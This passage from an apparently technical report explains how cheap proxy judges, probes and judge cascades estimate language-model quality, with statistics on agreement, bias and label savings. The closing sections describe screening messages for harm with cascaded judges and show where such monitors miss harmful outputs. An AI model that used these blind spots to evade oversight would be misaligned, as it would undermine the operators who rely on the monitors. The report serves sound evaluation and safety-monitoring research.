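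Those figures exclude preparation, which takes 5.9 hours to generate and mark the training answers for the base model and 2.5 hours to train the probe. The break-even formula for distilled judges gives 8.4 / (0.78 − 0.05), so the probe recovers this time after about 12 evaluations. Preparation takes 115 hours for the reasoning model, but each evaluation saves so much time that nine are enough to recover it. Evaluating 50 checkpoints of the base model takes 10.9 hours, including preparation, instead of 39, which is 3.6 times faster.

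The developer could also generate answers to fewer questions. Liu and colleagues compared the probe with a 2% sample of the benchmarks, which they considered equal in compute time over 50 evaluations. On MMLU, the probe's estimate was off by 1.6 points and the sample's by 3.2. But by their timings, 10.9 hours spread over 50 checkpoints is enough to answer about 28% of the test questions at each one. For MMLU that is roughly 3,900 questions, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. A sample of that size would probably have been more accurate than the probe.

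The probe is more attractive when there are hundreds of checkpoints or when results are needed within minutes. A developer can also train it on the monitoring questions, as Liu and colleagues suggest, because it has to work on later checkpoints but not on new questions.

### From early checkpoints to late ones

All these savings depend on using the same probe for a long time. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one, more than a million steps later. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, a probe trained at step 100,000 had an AUROC of 0.747 at step 656,000. Another design added trainable weights to the main model, and its AUROC fell from 0.674 at step 200,000 to 0.568 at the end, probably because the weights it had adapted to kept changing.

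Liu and colleagues conclude that the relationship between hidden states and correct answers stays the same during training. But part of this result could simply reflect that hard questions tend to stay hard. A probe that had learned to recognise them would keep a good AUROC even if it detected nothing about the checkpoint. AUROC compares questions within one checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether the average score has changed, which is what a developer monitoring training wants to know.

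On Apertus, another open model, a probe trained at step 400,000 still ordered the questions fairly well at the final checkpoint, but its predictions had become less accurate. Its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.781 to 0.743, while its mean squared error rose from 0.080 to 0.138. A probe trained on the final checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so retraining would have avoided some of the old probe's error.

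### What happened when the model got worse

The checkpoints in those tests came from successful training runs, but a warning system has to work when something goes wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore deliberately damaged the step-800,000 checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B by adding random noise to every weight, at 10% or 20% of the weights' typical size. The scores below are averages over all test questions, where 1 means every answer was correct.

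| Checkpoint | Actual score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.498 | 0.516 |
| 10% noise | 0.459 | 0.504 |
| 20% noise | 0.292 | 0.456 |

With the stronger noise, the model lost about two fifths of its score. The probe predicted a fall of 6 points when the true fall was more than 20, and its error grew from under 2 points to over 16. But the AUROC of the probe trained on the undamaged checkpoint fell only from 0.789 to 0.760, so a developer who relied on AUROC would have thought the probe still worked well.

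An alarm set for a 10-point fall in the predicted score would not have gone off. The threshold has to fit the probe's own predictions, so the developer needs to know how much they vary between healthy checkpoints. If they usually vary by 2 points, a 6-point fall would stand out, but the 1.2-point fall under the weaker noise would not, even though the model's actual score had fallen by 3.9 points.

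The predicted fall was about 30% of the real one in both cases, but two tests with artificial noise are too little evidence to justify multiplying every predicted fall by three. Real failures may also look different. A faulty batch of training data could damage only the model's coding, and an average over six benchmarks would show little of that damage. Separate alarms for each benchmark would help, though a benchmark with 64 questions gives a noisy signal.

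The probe probably underestimated the damage because its training data came from a single healthy checkpoint. The labels differed because the questions differed, so the data had no examples of the same question becoming harder for a worse model. Training on several checkpoints, including some damaged ones, might make the probe more sensitive to such changes. This matters less for probes on deployed traffic, which mainly have to pick out individual messages.

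Liu and colleagues consider the probe suitable as a frequent warning of substantial damage that takes little compute. The test supports this use if the developer treats a clear fall in the predicted score as a good reason to generate answers and measure the real score immediately, but treats an unchanged prediction as weak evidence that the model is fine. A developer could run the probe on every saved checkpoint and still generate answers at every tenth, whatever the probe predicts.

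## How accurate must a proxy judge be for the decision it supports?

How accurate a proxy judge must be depends on the decision its scores will be used to make. On Liu and colleagues' damaged checkpoint, the probe could still identify the hard questions but badly overestimated the average score. A developer could therefore have relied on it to find hard questions, but not to decide whether to stop the run.

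### Verdicts, rankings, gaps and rare failures

Developers most often quote raw agreement, the share of outputs on which two judges give the same verdict. This figure flatters a judge when most outputs pass. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with many constraints to follow, pairs of judges agreed on 94% to 96% of items. But about 90% of the judged items passed whichever model did the judging, so two judges would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

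κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was between 0.53 and 0.64.

The same judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. Each model's score averages thousands of verdicts, and mistakes that affect all models equally don't change their order.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares five judges with human votes on which answer was better in about 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems. The judges' median kappa with the votes was only 0.217. Still, two of the judges put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in the same order as the votes did, and two more got 30 right. The fifth got 21, barely more than the 18 expected by chance. A judge that often disagrees with people about single answers may or may not rank systems well,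 so the developer has to check the ranking separately.

A proxy judge can also rank models correctly but misstate the gaps between them. If three models truly pass 30%, 40% and 50% of tasks and the judge reports 39%, 45% and 51%, the order is correct but each gap looks 40% smaller than it is. That matters when the better model costs more to run and the developer has to decide whether it is worth the price.

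Rare failures are the hardest case. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are dangerous. A judge that passes everything agrees with the target measure on 99% of outputs but catches none of the dangerous ones. A judge that catches 80 of the dangerous outputs and wrongly rejects 19% of the safe ones, about 1,900, agrees on only 81%, and only about one in 25 of its rejections is correct.

### From error rates to a reported pass rate

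Two numbers describe a pass-or-fail judge better than one agreement figure. Let *θ* be the true pass rate, *a* the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and *f* its false-pass rate. Good outputs then add *θa* to the reported rate, and bad ones add (1 − *θ*)*f*:

reported pass rate = *θa* + (1 − *θ*)*f*.

In the human check, How2Judge accepted 81.4% of the good procedures and 20.4% of the bad ones. For a model that truly passes 30% of tasks, the measured pass rate would be 0.3 × 0.814 + 0.7 × 0.204 = 38.7%. If the model improved to 40%, the measured rate would be 44.8%, so a true gain of 10 points would appear as 6.1 points.

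The formula is equivalent to *f* + (*a* − *f*)*θ*, so the judge multiplies every true difference between models by *a* − *f*, here 0.61. This factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that gives every model the same score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an imperfect judge scores weak models too high and strong models too low. The judge's score matches the true score at *f*/(*f* + 1 − *a*), which is 52% for How2Judge.

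Smaller gaps take more outputs to detect. With separate samples for each model, distinguishing 38.7% from 44.8% as clearly as 30% from 40% takes about 2.9 times as many outputs. A developer can afford that if the proxy is ten times cheaper than the target, unless most of the money is spent on generating the answers.

The formula also shows that a judge with high agreement can still shrink gains substantially. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, two judges agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 checklist items, whereas How2Judge agreed with human annotators on only 80.5% of procedures. One *ARE-bench* judge passed 648 of the 1,764 items that the other failed, and failed 67 of the 8,110 that the other passed. If the stricter judge were the target measure, the lenient one would have *a* = 99.2% and *f* = 36.7%. Its *a* − *f* would be 0.62, so it would shrink a 10-point gain about as much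 as How2Judge does. Its agreement is higher than How2Judge's mainly because four fifths of the items pass.

All of this assumes that *a* and *f* are the same for every model in the comparison. Suppose a new checkpoint still truly passes 30% of tasks, but its mistakes are subtler and the false-pass rate *f* rises from 20.4% to 29.1%. How2Judge would then give a pass rate of 44.8%, the same as if the true rate had risen by 10 points.

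### Why error rates differ between models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example of unequal error rates. He compared two models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, so he could check every verdict. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, put it 12.7 points behind, and a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put it 11.5 points behind. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so a developer relying on either judge would have confidently chosen the worse model.

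Mistral Large had an *a* − *f* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The other judge's figures were 0.53 and 0.18. Fiedler picked this case, which covers two small models on one subject, to show a severe failure, but no one could have detected that failure from the raw scores.

Length is one reason error rates differ. If a judge rewards extra words, as How2Judge sometimes did, a model that writes more may have a higher false-pass rate than an equally good model that writes less. Fluency can mislead people too. In the first how-to pilots, Chang and colleagues found that many annotators either flagged every departure from the reference or missed indisputable failures in text that read coherently. As models improve, more of their remaining mistakes are likely to be in coherent text, so a judge that detected an early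 checkpoint's contradictions may miss a later checkpoint's wrong dosage.

A judge's own mistakes can also bias its scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses strong models' answers to mark the answers of other models. If a judge and another model give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially some from the same company or model family. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. Once a model becomes more accurate than its judge, its measured progress may therefore level off even though it is still improving. Subtle mistakes that the judge misses raise a strong model's score, while correct answers it doesn't recognise lower it, so the direction of the error is hard to guess.

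Some earlier studies attributed such favouritism to a judge's preference for its own writing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested that explanation on cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked the judge to choose again. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average vote of 39.1%, but subtracting its vote for the other models' bad answers left only 6.8 percentage points. Across four reproduced studies, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

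The rest varied a lot between judges. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. In *ComplexIF*, GPT-OSS 120B placed itself two ranks higher than the other two judges did. Chang and colleagues found no such effect on rankings, and Fiedler's Gemma judge was unfair to a Gemma model. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge from another company is safe or that one from the same company is biased. Roytburg and colleagues' result suggests looking first at the questions the judge can't answer, since it is unreliable on those questions whoever wrote the answer.

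Judges can also fail on outputs unlike those they learned from. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), Prometheus-2, a model trained to grade, agreed with six general-purpose judges at close to chance level (kappa 0.01 to 0.07). That benchmark covers agents calling software tools, which probably looks very different from the written answers Prometheus-2 was trained to grade. The accuracy of general-purpose models also varies by benchmark. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 both matched the reference verdicts about 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. On the harder answer pairs of *JudgeBench*, Gemini matched 96% and DeepSeek 79%.

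An average over several kinds of task can hide a judge's weakness on one of them. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 pick the best of four answers, counting ties as failures. It succeeded on 71.7% of examples overall but only 34.0% of those that tested precise formatting instructions. Averaging eight scores per answer, which breaks most ties, raised the formatting figure to 48.8%. The judge still failed on more than half of those examples, so a developer training a model to follow formats would do better with a program that checks them.

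### High correlations and near-equal checkpoints

The correlation between proxy and target scores can be high just because the models in the test are very different. In a test of seven models where the last three are nearly equal, for example, it can be high even if the proxy puts those three in the wrong order.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
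| Proxy score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 52 | 51 | 50 |

The correlation is 0.998 across all seven and −1 among E, F and G. A developer can use this proxy to find out whether G is better than A, but one who uses it to choose among E, F and G would pick the worst of the three.

Statisticians call this range restriction. If the true scores have a standard deviation *s* and the judge's errors, independent of those scores, have a standard deviation *e*, the expected correlation is roughly

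*s* / √(*s*² + *e*²).

If a judge's errors are 3 points, its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the true scores of models that vary by 15 points. For checkpoints from late in one run, whose true scores vary by 2 points, the same judge's correlation falls to 0.55 because the differences between checkpoints are smaller than its errors. A published correlation across many companies' models is therefore almost no evidence that a judge can choose between neighbouring checkpoints.

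Recent benchmarks show the same pattern. *ListQA* (2026) reports that judges with as few as four billion parameters ranked models almost exactly as its 120-billion-parameter default judge did. It advises caution with very close scores, because the judges' scores differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *ARE-bench* and *ComplexIF*, too, changing the judge mostly reordered models that were next to each other or had similar scores. Those swaps hardly affect the correlation between two judges' rankings, but they can change which checkpoint a developer picks from several good ones.

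Sampling error adds to the problem, and even a perfect judge would not remove it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose developers had been picking checkpoints with tests of about 36 questions, which have a margin of error of 16 points. When they retested on 500 examples, two of the scores at their best checkpoint fell, one from 66.7% to 55.6% and the other from 41.7% to 35.0%.

### Testing a judge by the decisions it leads to

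A more direct test is to count how often the proxy leads to the right choice. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) call this decision accuracy, the share of pairs in which the option that scores higher on the proxy also scores higher on the target. If there are no ties, it equals (*τ* + 1)/2, where *τ* is the Kendall correlation, so a *τ* of 0.6 means that the proxy picks the wrong option in one pair out of five.

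Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models predict which of 25 text collections is better for pretraining a larger model. Koh and colleagues and Patel and colleagues later tested their measures on the same decision. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on each collection, using three random seeds, which vary the starting weights and the order of the data. Training the 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100-hours. They judged each collection by the average score of its three largest models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the collections by the scores of models with 150 million weights identified the better collection in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

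The best proxy depended on the task. On two code benchmarks, the small models' accuracy was nearly useless for choosing, but the probability they gave to the correct answer reached a decision accuracy of 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, neither measure was much better than guessing.

Decision accuracy counts every wrong choice equally, even though picking a collection that is 0.1 points worse hardly matters and picking one that is 10 points worse can waste a whole training run. Reporting the average number of points lost as well would help. The target is also noisy. Repeated runs of the largest model on the same text could differ with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so some choices counted as wrong may be ties.

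Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to predict decision accuracy without training the large models. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's average score. They define noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of a one-billion-weight model ranged over 1.7 points in its last 30 checkpoints, so a gap of less than that between two such models could easily depend on when training stopped.

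The ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79 across benchmarks, though neither signal nor noise predicted it alone. Three changes meant to raise the ratio also improved decision accuracy. Averaging the scores of a model's last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on a 30-task average. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised it by 2.6 points. Switching the metric from accuracy to bits per byte had the largest effect, especially on mathematics. For Minerva MATH, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6, and decision accuracy rose from 51% to 90%.

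Both studies scored the models with answer keys, so a learned evaluator needs one more check. The signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistently a score separates models, and it can be high even when the score ranks them wrongly. For example, a judge that always favours longer answers could have a high ratio. Developers can compute the ratio from proxy scores alone, and a low value is a good reason to distrust a small gain. To trust a judge with a high value, they also need target scores for some of the checkpoints.

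Two papers from 2026 apply the same idea to other decisions. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tests language-model judges against human votes. Its best judges would lead to the wrong choice between two systems about 6% of the time, and its worst 42%. The paper covers nine systems, which is too few to tell whether those mistakes are random or systematic. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* sets up a test for choosing a checkpoint from a single run. A rule picks the checkpoint using a limited number of validation examples, and the researchers then measure it on separate examples, so a lucky validation score can't count as success.

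DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had to choose between two models fine-tuned to coach dental hygiene students. Five judges scored both models on seven qualities, and one model led in 29 of the 35 judge-quality combinations. But no quality met the rule the researchers had set, which required a clear difference in the same direction from every local judge that had passed their screening and at least one commercial judge, with none opposed. Part of the lead also came from the other model's answers that had been cut off. No dental expert has graded the answers, so nobody knows whether the judges were right.

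In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven test sets that used graded scales. When judges make the same mistakes, combining five of their votes can be little more accurate than using one.

### Checking a judge before a comparison

The check should use outputs from the models the developer wants to compare, on the same kinds of task. For a training run, that means at least one early and one late checkpoint. The developer scores a random sample of each model's outputs with the target measure, without showing the proxy's verdicts to any human graders, and calculates *a* and *f* for each model. If the tasks fall into distinct kinds, such as mathematics and formatting, the developer should calculate *a* and *f* separately for each kind.

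How2Judge's false-pass rate *f*, measured on 98 bad procedures, has a 95% interval of about 12% to 28%. Its acceptance rate *a*, measured on 102 good ones, has an interval of 74% to 89%. The interval for *a* − *f* is 0.50 to 0.72, so a reported gain of 6.1 points would correspond to a true gain of 8.5 to 12.2 points, provided the rates are the same for both models.

Testing that condition takes more labels. In the earlier example, a rise of 8.7 points in the false-pass rate looked the same as a 10-point gain in quality. With 100 bad outputs from each model and false-pass rates near 20%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of 11 points, too wide to rule out such a rise. About 160 bad outputs per model would narrow the margin to 8.7 points. Finding 160 bad outputs takes a random sample of about 230 if the model passes 30% of tasks, and about 1,600 if it passes 90%.

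Those samples would cost about $4,100 and $29,000 per model at the how-to project's rate of $18 per human-checked procedure. If the target is GPT-5's verdict, they cost about 50 cents and $3, so there is little reason to skip the check.

Human labels also contain errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) analyzes how they distort a judge's measured error rates. Suppose half of all outputs are good and annotators mislabel 10% of each kind. A perfect judge would then appear to accept 10% of bad outputs. A developer who knows the annotators' error rates can correct for them, but only if the judge and the annotators make their mistakes independently. They might not, since both could overlook a missing step in a smoothly written procedure. For important comparisons, it is worth having several people grade each output and measuring how often they disagree.

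Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in *a* − *f* between the models, with an interval, alongside the rates. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning against comparing the models' raw scores, but one that includes zero is weaker evidence that the comparison is safe. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the intervals included zero for both judges and the two models were almost exactly tied, yet the raw scores put one of them about 4 points ahead. When the reported gap is that small, the developer should score both models with the target measure on the same examples, or treat them as equal. Labelled samples can also correct a proxy's average score, but the correction has the same weakness if it uses one model's error rates to adjust another's score.

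The results of the check become outdated as the model changes. A developer should repeat it after each new stage of training, and whenever the answers become noticeably longer or the pass rate moves well outside the range already tested. Checks should be most frequent during reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts, because this training can shift the error rates directly. If only the judge or its prompt has changed, rerunning the judge on the old labelled outputs is enough to update both error rates for those outputs. A new checkpoint needs new labels, because the old ones don't cover its new mistakes.

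## How can a cheap judge and an expensive one be combined?

A developer can combine a cheap judge with an expensive one in two ways. To estimate how good a model is on average, the developer gets expensive verdicts on a random sample of outputs and uses them to correct the cheap judge's average. To decide what to do with each output, the developer runs the cheap judge on all of them and uses the expensive judge only on those that seem to need it. A cheap judge can be very good for one of these purposes and nearly useless for the other.

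### Correcting an average

Suppose people grade 200 randomly chosen how-to procedures from one checkpoint, and 34% pass. How2Judge passes 41% of the same 200 and 38.7% of 7,000 others. It is too lenient by 7 points on the procedures people graded. But it also passes a higher share of those 200 than of the 7,000, so the 200 were probably a little better than usual, and 34% is probably too high an estimate of the checkpoint's pass rate.

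Prediction-powered inference uses both facts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, for instance of which galaxies are spirals. If *y* is the average target score on the audit sample, *c* the cheap judge's average on that sample and *C* its average on the other outputs, the estimate is

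*C* − (*c* − *y*),

or 38.7 − (41 − 34) = 31.7%. The cheap judge's leniency raises *C* and *c* equally, so it cancels out. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is bad. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name of difference estimator.

A bad judge does make the estimate noisier, sometimes noisier than the audit sample alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight *λ*:

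*y* + *λ*(*C* − *c*).

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original method, and *λ* = 0 leaves out the cheap judge. For *n* audited outputs and *N* others, the best weight is the covariance of the cheap and target scores, divided by (1 + *n*/*N*) times the variance of the cheap scores. In practice the developer estimates it from the data. If the checkpoint's true pass rate is 30% and How2Judge has the error rates from its human check (it accepts 81.4% of good procedures and 20.4% of bad ones), the best weight is about 0.525. The estimate becomes 34 + 0.525 × (38.7 − 41) = 32.8%. The weight is well below 1 because How2Judge gets about a fifth of procedures wrong, so part of the gap between 41% and 38.7% comes from its errors.

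The table gives each method's standard error in this example and the number of audited procedures needed to reach the same precision without a cheap judge.

| Method | Standard error (points) | Equivalent audit sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 audited procedures alone | 3.24 | 200 |
| Original correction, 7,000 cheap scores | 3.14 | 212 |
| Tuned correction, 7,000 cheap scores | 2.67 | 294 |
| Tuned correction, unlimited cheap scores | 2.65 | 298 |

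The original correction hardly helps here, but the tuned one helps as much as 94 extra human labels would. Scoring more procedures with How2Judge would add almost nothing. With plenty of cheap scores, the share of labels saved is about the squared correlation between the cheap and target scores, which is 0.33 here. Saving 80% of the labels would require a correlation of about 0.9.

How2Judge's uncorrected average has a standard error of only 0.6 points, but it is 8.7 points too high. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured how misleading such precision can be by repeatedly sampling from translations that people had already scored in full, so the right answer was known. The 95% intervals from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, contained the true difference between two translation systems only about 30% of the time. After correction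 with a small human-scored sample, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

At $18 per human-checked procedure, the 94 labels saved are worth about $1,700, far more than the cost of 7,000 How2Judge verdicts. But every checkpoint needs its own audit sample, and auditing 20 checkpoints would cost $72,000. If the target is GPT-5's verdict, judging all 7,000 procedures costs about $15, so there is little to save. The correction is most useful when the target is human judgment and the developer has only a few models to report on, such as the finalists from a training run.

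### What the audit sample must look like

The audited outputs have to be a random sample of the outputs the developer wants to know about. If people grade only answers that users complained about, *c* − *y* measures How2Judge's error on those answers, which may be very different from its error on ordinary ones.

The cheap judge must also not have been trained on the audit labels. If How2Judge had been trained on the 200 human verdicts, its measured error on them could be close to zero, and the correction would not remove its real error on the other 7,000 procedures. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) uses house-price data to show what happens when this rule is broken. A developer with too few labels for separate training and audit sets can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which trains the predictor and corrects its errors with the same small set.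 This method's estimates were consistently more precise than those obtained by setting some of the labels aside for training.

In simulations by Gao and colleagues with small audit samples, the usual significance test after correction had a false positive rate above its nominal 5%. They offer a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences and counts how often this produces a difference as large as the observed one. With few labels, it controlled false positives better but was less likely to detect real differences. They also warn that estimating *λ* and the standard error from the same labels can understate the standard error. The 2.67-point figure in the example assumes that the best weight is known, so a real audit of 200 would do slightly worse.

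Another correction uses the judge's error rates to estimate the true pass rate, *θ*. The reported pass rate is *f* + (*a* − *f*)*θ*, where *a* and *f* are the shares of good and bad outputs that the judge accepts. A reported 38.7% therefore gives *θ* = (38.7 − 20.4) / (81.4 − 20.4) = 30%. The labelled outputs used to estimate *a* and *f* can come from an earlier test with a different pass rate, as long as *a* and *f* have stayed the same. The correction becomes unreliable when *a* − *f* is small, because it divides by that difference. Lee and colleagues calculated how many labels are needed to make the corrected score reliably less biased than the raw one. If a judge is right on a share *q* of both good and bad outputs, the number grows with 2*q*/(2*q* − 1)², so a judge that is right 60% of the time needs about seven times as many labels as one that is right 80% of the time.

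*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same idea to a pass mark. Suppose a company will release a model only if fewer than 5% of its procedures fail. How2Judge rejects 79.6% of bad procedures and 18.6% of good ones, so if exactly 5% of a model's procedures were bad, it would reject 0.05 × 79.6% + 0.95 × 18.6% = 21.7% of them overall. The company should compare How2Judge's rejection rate with 21.7%, minus a margin for sampling error and for uncertainty about the two rates. If it used 5% instead, even a perfect model would fail, because How2Judge would still reject about 18.6% of its procedures.

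### Comparing two models

Fiedler stresses that a correction measured on one model may be wrong for another. Each model in a comparison therefore needs its own audited outputs. It is best to audit both models' answers to the same prompts. The method then works on differences, with *y* as the average gap between the two models' target scores and *c* and *C* as the average gaps between the cheap judge's scores for them.

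Gao and colleagues tested this on six sets of translations from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Using different texts for the two systems instead of the same ones increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167%, depending on the set. They also ranked the automatic metrics by the share of human labels each one saves. The order was quite different from the usual rankings, which are based on how well a metric orders whole systems. A developer who wants to save labels should therefore choose a metric whose score differences on individual texts follow human differences. Even a metric that correlates negatively with human scores can help, because *λ* can be negative.

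For neighbouring checkpoints, the savings may be small. In the earlier example of two checkpoints tested on the same 1,000 examples, 7% of the examples were passed only by the new checkpoint and 3% only by the old one. If How2Judge graded them with its usual error rates and its errors were independent, most of the differences between its verdicts on the two checkpoints would be noise. The squared correlation between these differences and those in the human labels would be about 0.10, compared with 0.37 when estimating the old checkpoint's pass rate alone. The real figure could be higher, because mistakes that How2Judge makes on both answers to a prompt cancel out. Even so, the cheap judge would be unlikely to replace most of the human labels in such a close comparison.

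### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that these savings are limited when the model is at least as good as its judge. If the judge agrees with the target measure no more often than the model's outputs pass, even the best unbiased correction can save at most half the labels.

High agreement does not guarantee that a judge saves any labels. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are good, and the judge is right about 90 of the 100. At best, it rejects all ten bad answers and ten good ones. The squared correlation is then 0.44, which would save 44% of the labels. If the judge instead misses five bad answers and rejects five good ones, it would save only 20%. A judge that accepts every answer is also right about 90 of them, but it saves no labels.

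The proof assumes that both the target and the judge give pass-or-fail scores, and that every output has the same chance of being audited. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the target at least half the time but no more often than the model passes. It covers only unbiased methods that don't use prior knowledge of the judge's error rates on this model. Dorner and colleagues also showed that, under these conditions, the tuned form of prediction-powered inference is the best unbiased method.

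The limit does not apply to the how-to example, because How2Judge would agree with people on about 80% of procedures and the model passes only 30%. Even so, the saving is only a third. If the model improved until it passed 85% and How2Judge's error rates stayed the same, the limit would apply and the saving would fall to 24%. The cheap judge becomes less useful as the model improves, which is also when human experts' time is likely to be most expensive.

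Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings on real data. On MMLU, they marked models' answers against another model's answers instead of the answer key, and on MT-Bench they used GPT-4's choices in place of experts'. The saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below half even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, also a weaker model, so the limit is a fair guide somewhat beyond its formal conditions.

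Several changes to the setup can raise the limit. A judge can report the probability that an answer is right rather than just pass or fail it. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, this always increased the savings. They slightly exceeded half when the model being evaluated was Llama 3 70B, but not when it was Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. Auditing some kinds of output more heavily than others rarely took the savings past half for leading models. A judge can save more labels if it makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from 50% of the labels to 75%. A judge could have this advantage when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

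More recent methods are consistent with the proof because they work under different conditions. Gao and colleagues estimate differences between systems from graded scores, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary by kind of output. If a developer already has reliable limits on those rates, such a method could save more than half the labels. But the limits have to be right for the new model, and assuming they are is risky, because Fiedler gives an example of a judge that could hardly tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones.

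### Screening every message

A corrected average doesn't show which messages are harmful. To stop those, an operator can use a cascade, in which the cheap judge escalates some messages to the expensive one. The average cost per message is

cheap cost + escalated share × expensive cost.

Suppose a cheap judge costs 1 unit per message and an expensive one costs 100. If the cheap judge reads every message and escalates 5% of them to the expensive judge, the average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per message, compared with 100 for using the expensive judge on everything.

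The expensive judge still accounts for five of those six units. Halving the share of messages escalated to it would lower the total to 3.5 units, while halving the cost of the cheap judge would lower it only to 5.5. It can therefore be worth using a more expensive first stage that escalates fewer messages. A first stage that costs 2 units, catches as many harmful messages and escalates 3% of messages lowers the total to 5 units.

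Suppose the cheap judge escalates 90 of the 100 harmful messages. The expensive judge flags 95% of the harmful messages it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Cost per message (units) | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge alone | 1 | 90 | 49,910 |
| Expensive judge alone | 100 | 95 | 9,999 |
| Cascade | 6 | about 86 | about 500 |

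The cascade flags far fewer harmless messages than the expensive judge alone because it flags a message only when both judges do. About 15% of its flags are correct, compared with 1% for the expensive judge alone. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the harmless messages that the cheap judge escalates look suspicious and are harder to tell from harmful ones. If the expensive judge wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, the cascade would raise about 2,500 false alarms, a quarter as many as the expensive judge alone.

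These counts determine what the operator can do with a flag. If a person needs two minutes to review each one, reviewing the cascade's 585 daily flags takes almost 20 hours, and reviewing the expensive judge's 10,094 takes over 330. If the system blocks flagged messages automatically, the cascade wrongly blocks one harmless message in 2,000.

Delays also matter if users have to wait for the verdict. If the expensive judge takes four seconds, the average delay is 0.2 seconds, but 50,000 users a day wait the full four seconds, nearly all of them for a harmless message. The operator can avoid this by delivering answers first and checking them afterwards, but then harmful answers reach users before the verdict arrives.

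### What the cheap judge misses

The ten harmful messages that the cheap judge clears never reach the expensive judge, so even a perfect expensive judge would catch only 90 of the 100. Adding more stages would make this worse. If three stages in a row each forward 95% of the harmful messages they receive, about 14% are lost.

The operator can catch more harmful messages by lowering the threshold for escalation, but each additional catch costs more. Suppose that escalating 10% of messages instead of 5% raises the number of harmful messages escalated from 90 to 95 a day. The cost rises from 6 to 11 units per message, which adds five million units a day. Each of the five extra catches therefore costs a million units, compared with about 67,000 for each of the first 90. Whether the extra catches are worth the cost depends on how bad the harm is.

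A random audit of the cleared messages would take too long to find the misses. Only ten of the 950,000 cleared messages are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing any of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the expensive judge would have to check around 250,000 cleared messages. That would take 25 million units, about four times as much as the day's screening. Audits work better if they concentrate on messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. To estimate the total number of misses from such an audit, the operator has to weight each miss by the inverse of its probability of being selected, and still has to check some low-scoring messages.

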